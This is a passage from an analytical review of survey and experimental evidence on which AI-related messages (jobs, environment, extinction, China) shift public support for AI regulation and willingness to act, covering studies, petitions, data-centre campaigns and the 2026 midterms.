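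One exercise did randomly assign respondents to different wordings. Diffusion asked how important it was for the British government to create strong laws to regulate AI, and varied the end of the question. Adding "rather than relying on technology from the United States" raised the result by 10 points nationally, while adding "before China does" raised it by only 2. With about 920 people per version, the 10-point rise is unlikely to be chance, but the 2-point rise easily could be. However, the American version combines two issues, so people who dislike depending on American technology could call it important without wanting stricter rules than anyone else.

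Stone warns that the China wording divides people, because importance fell by 16 points in a group called the Uncertain Middle. This group is about 11% of the sample, so only about 100 of its members saw each version, and the margin of error on the fall is roughly 20 points. The fall is therefore weak evidence that mentioning China backfires, even in this group.

### Quotations without their authors

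In January 2026, Toscano and Stone reported a test of five quotations from public figures, shown in random order and without names. Removing the names stops respondents from judging a quotation by the speaker's party, so a Democrat can't reject Senator Hawley's words merely because they are his. It also means the test can't show how the quotations would do in a campaign, where people would know who said them.

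Voters agreed most, at 60%, with a statement by Pope Leo XIV urging people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Hawley's statement that AI is against the working man came next, with 44% agreeing. For Altman's prediction that faster scientific progress would greatly improve people's lives, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. For Sacks's call to cut red tape and help American companies win, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. The investor Marc Andreessen came last with a statement calling AI possibly the best thing civilisation had ever created and its development a moral obligation, with which 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

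Toscano and Stone conclude that voters prefer careful stewardship or even condemnation of AI to lavish praise of it. The results point that way, but some of the quotations are easier to agree with than others. Few people oppose moral discernment, and even an executive who opposes every proposed AI law could agree with the Pope. Hawley's statement makes several harsh claims, including that AI serves "a rich and powerful elite". For 44% to agree with all of that is arguably more impressive than for 60% to agree with the Pope. None of the five quotations warned of extinction, so the test can't show how such a warning would compare.

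Agreement with a quotation may also reflect people's existing opinions more than the quotation itself. Elsewhere in the survey, 29% of voters called AI intriguing or exciting, close to the 32% who agreed with Andreessen. Toscano and Stone take this as a sign that respondents were paying attention. That seems fair, but if the people who agreed with Andreessen mostly liked AI already, their agreement isn't evidence that he persuaded them.

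### Do people know what persuades them?

People are bad at reporting whether a message has changed what they think or do. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that when pollsters ask whether some piece of information makes people more or less supportive of a policy, people often answer with how much they support the policy. For example, a woman who already strongly favours safety testing will probably say that a story about a chatbot harming a child makes her more supportive, even if it didn't change her view, because "no" sounds like opposition.

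Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion, then asking what it would have been if they had not known the information. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of the change. People still have to imagine an alternative, but they can express their support directly instead of through a question about change. The four mistakes listed in *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* do not affect the finding that the usual question gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than this method does.

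The MaxDiff question has a similar weakness. When asked which of four messages would most likely make them act, people may choose the issue that already matters most to them. That would explain why jobs and children did well regardless of tactic, since people choosing by issue wouldn't care much how a message presented it. The ranking would then be a good guide to what worries Americans, but not to what would change their minds. People who have never considered losing control of AI might have much more room to become concerned than people who are already furious about AI and jobs.

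People are also bad at guessing which messages will persuade others. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, compared such predictions with the messages' measured effects. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, they collected 172 written political messages and asked political professionals and ordinary people which ones would work. Both groups did barely better than chance. This is evidence against relying on either campaigners' instincts or focus groups to choose messages.

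Predicting other people's reactions differs somewhat from picking a favourite. The messages in a professional collection may also all be fairly competent, and so hard to tell apart. An AI message about job losses and one about extinction are much less alike, so people might do better than chance at choosing between them.

General rules about persuasion aren't much more reliable. Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock analysed the complete archive of experiments from a company that tests political advertisements. They found small but meaningful differences in how well the advertisements persuaded people. Common theories about what makes advertising work were of limited use in predicting which would do best, and how useful they were depended on the context. So even if messages about jobs were more persuasive in October 2025, they may not be in another year or with another audience.

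Ratings and rankings have some uses. People are unlikely to finish watching or to share an advertisement they find ridiculous, and it can't persuade them once they have switched it off. But campaigners make a mistake when they treat the most popular message as the most persuasive.

A survey experiment with random assignment, such as Social Change Lab's British trial of willingness to act, is a proper test of persuasion, but it needs many more people than a ranking does. If half the control group supports a policy, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise. Comparing six themes with a control group would take about 11,000 people, and testing all 18 messages individually about 30,000, compared with the 1,063 in the MaxDiff study.

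Campaigners could save money by ranking the messages and dropping the lowest-ranked ones before running the experiment. But they might drop the most persuasive message if stated preferences predict persuasion as poorly as these studies suggest.

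## Randomised experiments on concern and policy support

Randomised experiments have shown fairly convincingly that reading a few headlines about extinction makes people rate AI as somewhat more dangerous. It is much less clear whether such warnings increase support for stricter rules for AI companies, or whether warnings about jobs or children would have a larger effect.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

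Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. To test it, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the New York Times, so that the extinction, immediate-harm and positive versions would differ in content but not in tone. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 British people in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

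People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harms higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 points in June on a scale from 1 to 5. Both differences are small, at about 6% or 7% of the scale's range.

The June study also used a ten-point scale. The rise was 0.31 points, only about 3% of the scale's range, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. If all 69 had been false, three or four would still have passed the usual 5% test by chance.

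The extinction headlines did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In May, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. This is the best evidence in the three studies that extinction headlines distract from immediate harms, but it falls just short of significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). In June, with more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In February, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Any side effect may have been to make people slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

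Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate harms. Human extinction would have a greater impact than any immediate harm, so many people were probably not picturing it when they answered, even if they had just read about it.

The results cover effects on individual readers. Critics of extinction talk also worry about its effects on newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. A hearing on rogue AI could push a bill on deepfakes off the calendar even if every voter cared about both, and an online survey can't test whether this happens.

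Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and a petition, but their article analyses only people's views of what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter. The article is therefore good evidence about concern, but it doesn't show whether extinction headlines raise support for rules on AI.

### Fear, hope and support for a pause

A smaller experiment did compare support for rules. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (existential risk) describes a study of 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different article and a control group read none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fear version stopped there, the hope version described promising work on reducing the danger,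 and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

The fear article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the people who read it rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the FDA regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three weren't statistically significant. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted the results nevertheless reports that hope creates greater support for regulation. With about 300 people per group and support near 70%, as in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about seven points, so hope may be slightly better or slightly worse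 than fear at winning support.

The evidence that fear increases support is better for a six-month pause on some AI development. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a pause, and people who felt more hopeful supported it less. This seems reasonable, since someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to want a pause.

Johanna also found that people supported regulation more if they felt afraid, thought regulation would work or found the article credible. The fear article was less credible than the others, which may have reduced support for regulation among its readers. However, Johanna randomly assigned only the articles, so the link between fear and support may not be causal. Someone who already distrusted AI might feel more fear while reading and would have supported regulation anyway.

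A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that the study also used only one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna admits to testing too many things without solid hypotheses and asks readers to interpret the results with caution.

### Beliefs about AI move more than views on regulation

Several experiments suggest that it's easier to change what people think of AI than what they want the government to do about it. In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article on either the benefits or the dangers of AI for jobs, health care, education and public safety. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. The negative article lowered people's ratings of AI's impact by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The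 positive article didn't reduce support for regulation. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this check didn't apply to the control group, so the groups may also have differed a little in how carefully they read.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found much the same with messages about energy. They told some of their 2,142 American participants that AI could save energy, and others that its electricity use rivalled that of whole countries. Participants gave all their answers on scales from −100 to 100.

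| Outcome | After the positive message | After the negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for more environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative message changed beliefs more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. People who accept that AI wastes electricity may still doubt that the government would do anything useful about it. Views on subsidies moved much more after the positive message, probably because it was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidies were for. This suggests that campaigners who want a particular law should describe the problem it would solve.

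Brodeur and colleagues say in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but this result wasn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069). They used one-sided tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. This is legitimate because they had registered their predictions. In a two-sided test, though, even the rise in support after negative messages (p = 0.027) would narrowly miss the 5% level, at about p = 0.054.

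It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The message about electricity also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, so a warning about one ordinary harm can apparently make people more pessimistic about AI as a whole.

### Warnings about jobs

Some of the best experimental evidence is on warnings about job losses. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested these warnings in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read a statement by a pessimisticyet fictitious politician, a statement by an optimistic one, or no statement. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers, while the optimistic one predicted new jobs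 and promised to promote AI.

In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

Results for particular policies were more mixed than those for the very vague idea that politicians should intervene. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose by similar small amounts after every statement, including the optimistic one, perhaps because hearing any politician talk about AI led people to select a few more policies. The pessimistic and optimistic groups did differ clearly over taxing companies that use robots. Campaigners therefore can't assume that voters who become worried about jobs will support mandatory safety testing, which wasn't among the nine policies offered.

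Telling people that a danger is closer doesn't seem to make them much more worried. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who heard 2026 weren't significantly more alarmed than those who heard a distant date. The title is misleading, since most Americans do expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Menon concludes that beliefs about automation are "stubborn". People may already have had a date in mind, or may not have believed the one in the survey.

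Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In the example script, AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and corporations plan to keep the profits. The script then promises a guaranteed job, health care with no premiums and protection from losing one's home.

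*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, calls the job-loss claim false and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". The objection to the 75% figure is fair. More simply, the result doesn't help much here because the outcome was support for a party, which a video could raise without changing anyone's mind about AI rules. Viewers may have liked the free health care.

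The FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues, gives almost the opposite advice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and instead explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. Blue Rose was looking for videos that win votes, whereas FrameWorks wants the public to understand how AI affects society, and a message that makes people furious may not help them do so.

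The advice draws on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people, according to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). That total covers all three methods, so fewer people took part in the experiments. The tests ended in August 2024, nearly two years before the report came out and well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

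No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned warnings about extinction, jobs and children and then asked everyone about the same AI rule. Comparing the existing experiments is no substitute, because they used different questions and scales in different countries. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June 2026, will measure support for AI regulation, but it focuses on the labour market and plans only 250 people for each main group. On a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on a difference between two such groups would be eight or nine percentage points, which is larger than the effect of the jobs warning in the study by Battiston and colleagues.

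### Before-and-after tests without a control group

Early tests of extinction messages found much larger effects, largely because they had no control group. In one, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of extinction risk, showed articles and videos about AI and extinction to 500 Americans and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

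Some of that rise is probably real, since Hoes and Gilardi also found that extinction messages raise perceived risk. But people who answer a question, watch a video about AI killing everyone and then answer the same question again can guess what the researcher hopes to see. The Observatory also reported how many people became more aware of the risk. On one measure, it counted anyone who gave a higher percentage the second time as a success and anyone who gave a lower one as no effect, so nearly half would have counted as successes even if everyone had answered at random both times.

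Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds is even worse. In a small pilot by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal rules. Graham and Coppock showed that people often answer such questions by reporting how much they support the policy, rather than whether their support has changed. The jobs warning in the three-country experiment raised demand for intervention by only 6.7 points, so it is hard to believe that three minutes of reading changed the minds of close to 80% of people.

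*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard in March 2026. The survey was limited by the lack of a control group and by an audience that had chosen to attend. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, then answered Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and finally took audience questions.

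About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered the surveys before and after it. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven wide ranges, and the middle answer moved up one range. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

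The test Kestin and Soares used shows that 29 upward changes against 6 downward are very unlikely to be random, but it can't show what caused them. Persuasion is a good candidate, but so is social pressure, which they acknowledge. Respondents had just spent an hour in a room with a speaker who expects everyone to die. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate its effect. The organisers could have dealt with much of this by adding a control group, for example by drawing lots among people who wanted to attend and, on the same evening, surveying those who weren't picked.

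Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. These groups are very small, but an argument plausibly has more effect on people who haven't heard it before. If so, extinction messages might affect the general public more than they affected this audience. However, people who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably more open to the idea than most.

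### When most people already agree

Before the Harvard event, 93% of the 89 people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Afterwards 96% did, a gain of two or three people. Agreement couldn't rise much because so few people were left to persuade, which is known as a ceiling effect. The share who strongly agreed had more room to grow, and it rose from 73% to 85%.

Ceiling effects matter for AI policy because so many rules start out popular. In the three-country experiment, the jobs warning won over about 19% of the people who would otherwise not have wanted intervention (6.7 out of 36). Suppose a warning did equally well with the guaranteed off switch, which 86% of voters supported in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Support would rise by

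(6.7 / 36) × 14 = 2.6 points.

A study would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, compared with about 760 for the original 6.7 points. A smaller study would probably find nothing, and a campaigner might wrongly conclude that the message had failed.

A ceiling effect can also make a less effective message look more effective. People already rate AI's immediate harms, such as deepfakes, as likely, so headlines about those harms have less room to raise concern about their subject than headlines about extinction do. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about policies that divide people more evenly, or by making people choose between policies. For instance, only 21% of voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to mandatory guardrails, which leaves plenty of room for a message to raise that share.

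### Decay and opposing messages

Most of these experiments measured opinion within minutes of the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. The American presidential election and the fall of the German government came in between, and probably made the experiment's fictional politician harder to remember. If the four groups shrank at similar rates, each had about 750 people left, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them was nearly five points. The follow-up would probably have detected the jobs warning's effect if it had persisted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half that size.

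Research on other political topics also suggests that much of a message's persuasive effect wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to a chatbot remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 14% of the chatbots' effect remained after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the jobs warning faded at those rates, its 6.7-point effect would shrink to between 2.4 and 2.8 points after a month and about 0.9 points after five to ten months. It might well fade faster, because a short statement can't respond to a person's objections as a chatbot can. However, campaigns repeat their messages, and none of the AI framing experiments tested repetition.

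Campaigns also face opposing arguments, and Battiston and colleagues came closest to testing this with a balanced statement. In it, the politician called the future uncertain, described the benefits and dangers of AI, and promised both to promote it and to protect workers. The statement raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic statement. Mentioning the benefits seems to have weakened the warning's effect, though the gap of 2.7 points is barely larger than its margin of error of about 2.5.

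One politician calmly giving both sides is much gentler than an AI company's advertisement calling the warning nonsense. The optimistic statement, which carried the industry's message, is a better guide to what such an advertisement might do. It lowered demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, a group whose support campaigners for AI rules would expect to have already.

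## What moves people to act

Large majorities of Americans want rules for AI, but very few choose candidates based on the issue. After the November 2026 midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In the poll Jain discusses, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues.

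Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports an exit poll in which a majority of voters called data centres a top issue, which seems to contradict Cygnal's poll. Both results can be right. Voters can call any number of issues "top" when asked about each one separately, whereas Cygnal's 1% looks like the result of making people choose a single issue. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill could also call data centres a top issue and still say the cost of living decided their vote. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* makes a similar point about Britain, where people encounter AI as part of issues they already rank highly, through pricing algorithms, hiring tools and hospital appointments.

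Low salience matters most when people choose between candidates. Each voter has one vote per race, so AI will decide that vote only if it matters more to the voter than inflation, health care and every other issue. Signing a petition about AI doesn't require anyone to give up another cause, so people might sign even if AI is their tenth priority.

### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab's trial of March 2026 is the most direct test so far of which AI harms make people willing to act. The preregistered trial included 3,467 British adults. In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the Lab says it tested 11 arguments, on subjects including environmental damage, job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and human extinction. Environmental damage ranked first, jobs much lower and extinction last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives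 four scores from the Lab's index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

The top argument, environmental harm, scored exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab set the best result to 100 and scaled the others to match. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Neither account explains what zero stands for. It can't be the weakest argument, because extinction came last and still scored 14. If zero is the willingness of people who read no argument, extinction raised willingness by about a seventh as much as environmental harm did. The same scores could come from increases of 1.4 and 10 percentage points, a difference that would matter a great deal to a campaign, or of 0.3 and 2 points, which would hardly matter.

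The size of the trial also limits how reliably it can rank the arguments. If each person read one argument, and the Lab had a control group of the same size, each group had about 290 people (3,467 / 12). On a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on a difference between two such groups is about eight points. A rating scale would be more precise, but chance could still explain much of the order in the middle of the ranking.

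The Lab calls environmental impacts "the strongest predictor of willingness to act", a phrase that fits a correlation better than the effect of a randomly assigned message. People who care more about AI's environmental damage may also be more willing to act. Such a correlation could appear even if the argument persuaded nobody, because Britain's environmental movement has spent decades teaching its supporters to sign petitions, march and write to their MPs. This objection fails if the index compares groups that read different arguments.

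According to the forum post, more than one in four participants also signed a real petition asking for AI to be regulated. This is better evidence of willingness to act than any index. But neither account reports whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction, or how many would have signed without reading anything. The result therefore shows that many British adults will sign a petition when someone puts it in front of them, but not which message campaigners should use. The Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, included a plan to compare how different harms affect people's willingness to sign petitions and join campaign groups. That comparison would be far more useful to campaigners than the index.

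The Lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The forum post makes the stronger claim that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But as with fear in Johanna's study, the link may not be causal, because people who already disliked AI companies may have been both angrier and more eager to act.

Finding a danger threatening seems different from wanting to do something about it. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* mentions research by the Lab, new at the time of the trial, in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. If weapons are the most frightening harm but environmental damage is the most mobilising, a campaigner who picks the most alarming messages will miss the ones most likely to move people to act.

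The forum post warns against using concern as a proxy for mobilisation, but then makes a version of that mistake. It suggests that children and AI companions would be a powerful combination because 69% of parents in five countries worry about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. The combination may well be powerful, but the 69% measures only concern. The trial tested relationship harms without the focus on children, and they did poorly.

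### Why jobs ranked higher in America

Jobs scored a middling 58 in Britain but came first in the American MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues. The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, so there is little need to explain the gap by national differences, such as Americans' risk of losing health insurance along with a job.

The MaxDiff test had no environmental messages, and jobs might have ranked below water shortages and electricity bills if it had included them. The results match where the two lists overlap. Jobs did better than extinction in both countries, and better than harm to relationships in Britain and mental health in America, which are fairly similar themes.

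Some evidence also suggests that environmental messages work on Americans. Brodeur and colleagues found that telling Americans about AI's electricity use slightly raised their support for regulation, but the researchers didn't test a jobs message or ask anyone to act. When Gallup asked Americans in 2026 why they opposed a data centre in their area, the most common reasons were environmental, including water, energy, noise and air pollution.

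The outcomes also differ, because people in the MaxDiff test guessed which message would make them act, while the Lab recorded how willing people were to act after reading an argument. The American focus groups suggested that many people worry about their jobs without seeing the danger as political, so messages about jobs could do better in the MaxDiff test than in the Lab's.

Wording could account for the rest. One sentence made mental health score poorly in the MaxDiff test, and a dull paragraph on jobs or a vivid one on rivers could likewise have changed the order in Britain. Testing both sets of messages in both countries, with the environment added to the American list, would separate these explanations. For now, the difference in topics listed explains most of the puzzle, and the difference in outcomes is the next most likely explanation.

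### More support but no more signatures

Battiston and colleagues also measured willingness to act in their experiment on AI and jobs. People in the United States, Germany and Italy read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. After giving their views on policy, they could say that they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, which read no statement, 45% chose a petition: 17% the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

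| Statement | People in group | Wanting politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2,650 | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | 2,691 | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | 2,773 | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should do something, but it didn't make them noticeably more willing to sign. This is the clearest experimental case of a message increasing support without noticeably increasing willingness to act, because the same people answered both questions within a few minutes.

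According to the study's title, politicising AI reduces its "mobilization potential". That describes the balanced and optimistic statements but not the pessimistic one, which is the closest of the three to what a campaigner would say. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about 2.5 points on each effect, so the pessimistic statement may have helped or hurt a little.

Most of the optimistic statement's effect was on the pessimistic petition, where willingness to sign fell by 2.3 points. This is not very surprising, since people who have just read that AI will create jobs have less reason to demand protection from it. The balanced statement reduced willingness to sign the optimistic petition by 3.4 points. Most of the overall fall in willingness to sign came from people without a clear prior view of AI and jobs, perhaps because a politician's speech made the subject seem more complicated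 or more political than they had thought.

The procedure itself may also have put people off. Everyone who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and almost a quarter made four or more mistakes. The control group had no statement and no such quiz. If the quiz irritated people enough to lower their goodwill by three points, the pessimistic statement must have raised it by about as much, since its readers finished level with the control group. In that case, the statement did mobilise people. Giving the control group an unrelated text and a similar quiz would have settled the question.

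Most people who said they would sign the petition didn't. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign and about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The link to Change.org appeared only at the end of the survey, because the polling company wouldn't allow it earlier, and signing meant leaving the survey for a public website. Over a quarter of participants signed the Lab's British petition, possibly because it was easier to sign. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so all the effects in the table are on intentions.

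They calculate that 3% would be 6.8 million signatures in the United States. Getting that many would require every adult to take the survey and reach the link at the end.

The signatures also fit poorly with the idea that anger makes people act. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. In the follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition with anger and fear less than the other two. Angry people can still sign a calmly worded petition, but campaigners shouldn't assume that an angrier text will collect more signatures.

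None of the three statements mentioned extinction, so this experiment can't show whether a politician who warned of it would put people off signing.

### Data centres and the London march

Outside surveys, far more people have acted against data centres than against the risk of extinction. According to the forum post, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centre projects in 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first quarter. In Seattle, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt frontier AI development, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came.

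The forum post compares those 300 marchers with the more than 1,800 people who signed a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where the developer's project did not go ahead. It describes the contrast as the Lab's finding "written in behaviour". But signing a petition takes a minute and marching through London takes most of a day, so the numbers would differ even if people cared equally about both causes.

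The march was not purely about extinction. Transformer describes it as a joint event with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Pull the Plug put the total for the whole day at 500. Many marchers talked about data centres and water, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI companies use their work. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while another speaker barely mentioned AI and talked about corporate power. So fewer than 300 people marched because they feared extinction, though that was still probably more than the few dozen who had attended PauseAI's protest the previous summer.

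The larger problem is that the two kinds of campaign differ in many ways besides their message. People near a proposed data centre expect it to affect them directly, through higher bills, a strained water supply or noise. They can attend a hearing on a known date, where officials can refuse permission. They often know each other already, through churches, schools or residents' associations. A march past Google DeepMind's offices has none of these advantages. Someone equally worried about extinction and losing their water supply would still have good reason to choose the hearing over the march.

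A Dutch case shows that local concerns can drive effective opposition to a data centre without fear of AI. In February 2021, Meta proposed a data centre outside Zeewolde, a town of just over 22,000 people, that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Residents petitioned against it, and 20 activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion occupied part of the council building. The council approved the project anyway, but a party opposed to it then won a majority in local elections, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state-owned land, and Meta gave up by July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Waging Nonviolence also reports that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Some of the extra opposition may be about AI, but people evidently can object to a large industrial building nearby without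 disliking the technology's long-term effects.

A fairer test would keep the place and the decision the same. Campaigners could post a leaflet about water to a random half of the households near a proposed data centre and a leaflet about extinction to the other half, then count how many from each half come to the hearing. The water leaflet would probably bring more people, since it is about the decision being made, but it might not for a hearing on a bill to require safety testing.

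### The midterm elections of November 2026

Local ballot measures give the best evidence on how people vote when the question is only about data centres. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. These measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so that rate may not hold across American towns. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their community. Ballot measures let people act on that opposition without having to weigh AI against issues like inflation in the same vote.

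It is much harder to tell whether AI changed votes for candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centre projects. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats, who also won control of Congress. But Democrats did very well overall and their candidates ran on several issues, so they may not have won because they opposed data centres.

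Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) comes closer to a test by rating every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated, 13 (87%) were boosters, but that figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of House Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote. In Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican in Congress was on the booster side on data centres. Only two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores.

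*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, lost. These losses are also weak evidence that voters were reacting to AI, because Republicans in close races often lost that night whoever paid for their advertisements. The most suggestive case is South Carolina, where the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling Senator Graham "Data Center Darline". The advertisements also accused the senator of neglecting living costs, so Andrews's win can't be attributed to AI alone.

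According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), the campaign group Climate Power says a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. But people who had just voted Democrat would probably have preferred the Democrats on most issues, and a party can have a lead that large on an issue that decides almost nobody's vote.

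Cygnal's 1% is also an imperfect measure, since voters don't always know what swayed them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the webinar Mills covered that voters were angry less about "any one very specific thing happening with AI" than about losing control of a fast-changing world. That feeling could help a challenger without appearing as "AI" in a list of issues. Still, AI probably decided few votes for Congress, and where it did, the likely reason was data centres and their costs. Nothing in these results suggests that fear of extinction moved a noticeable number of votes.

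### Whom should campaigners try to move?

Some campaigners accept that talking about extinction doesn't move most people but want to keep doing it, partly because they don't need to persuade most people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction in public, but concedes that the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used the message to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. If a few hundred legislators decide what becomes law, a message that persuades them may be more useful than one that draws a large public audience. But legislators who accept the argument may still want to know that voters will support them before they take on a powerful industry.

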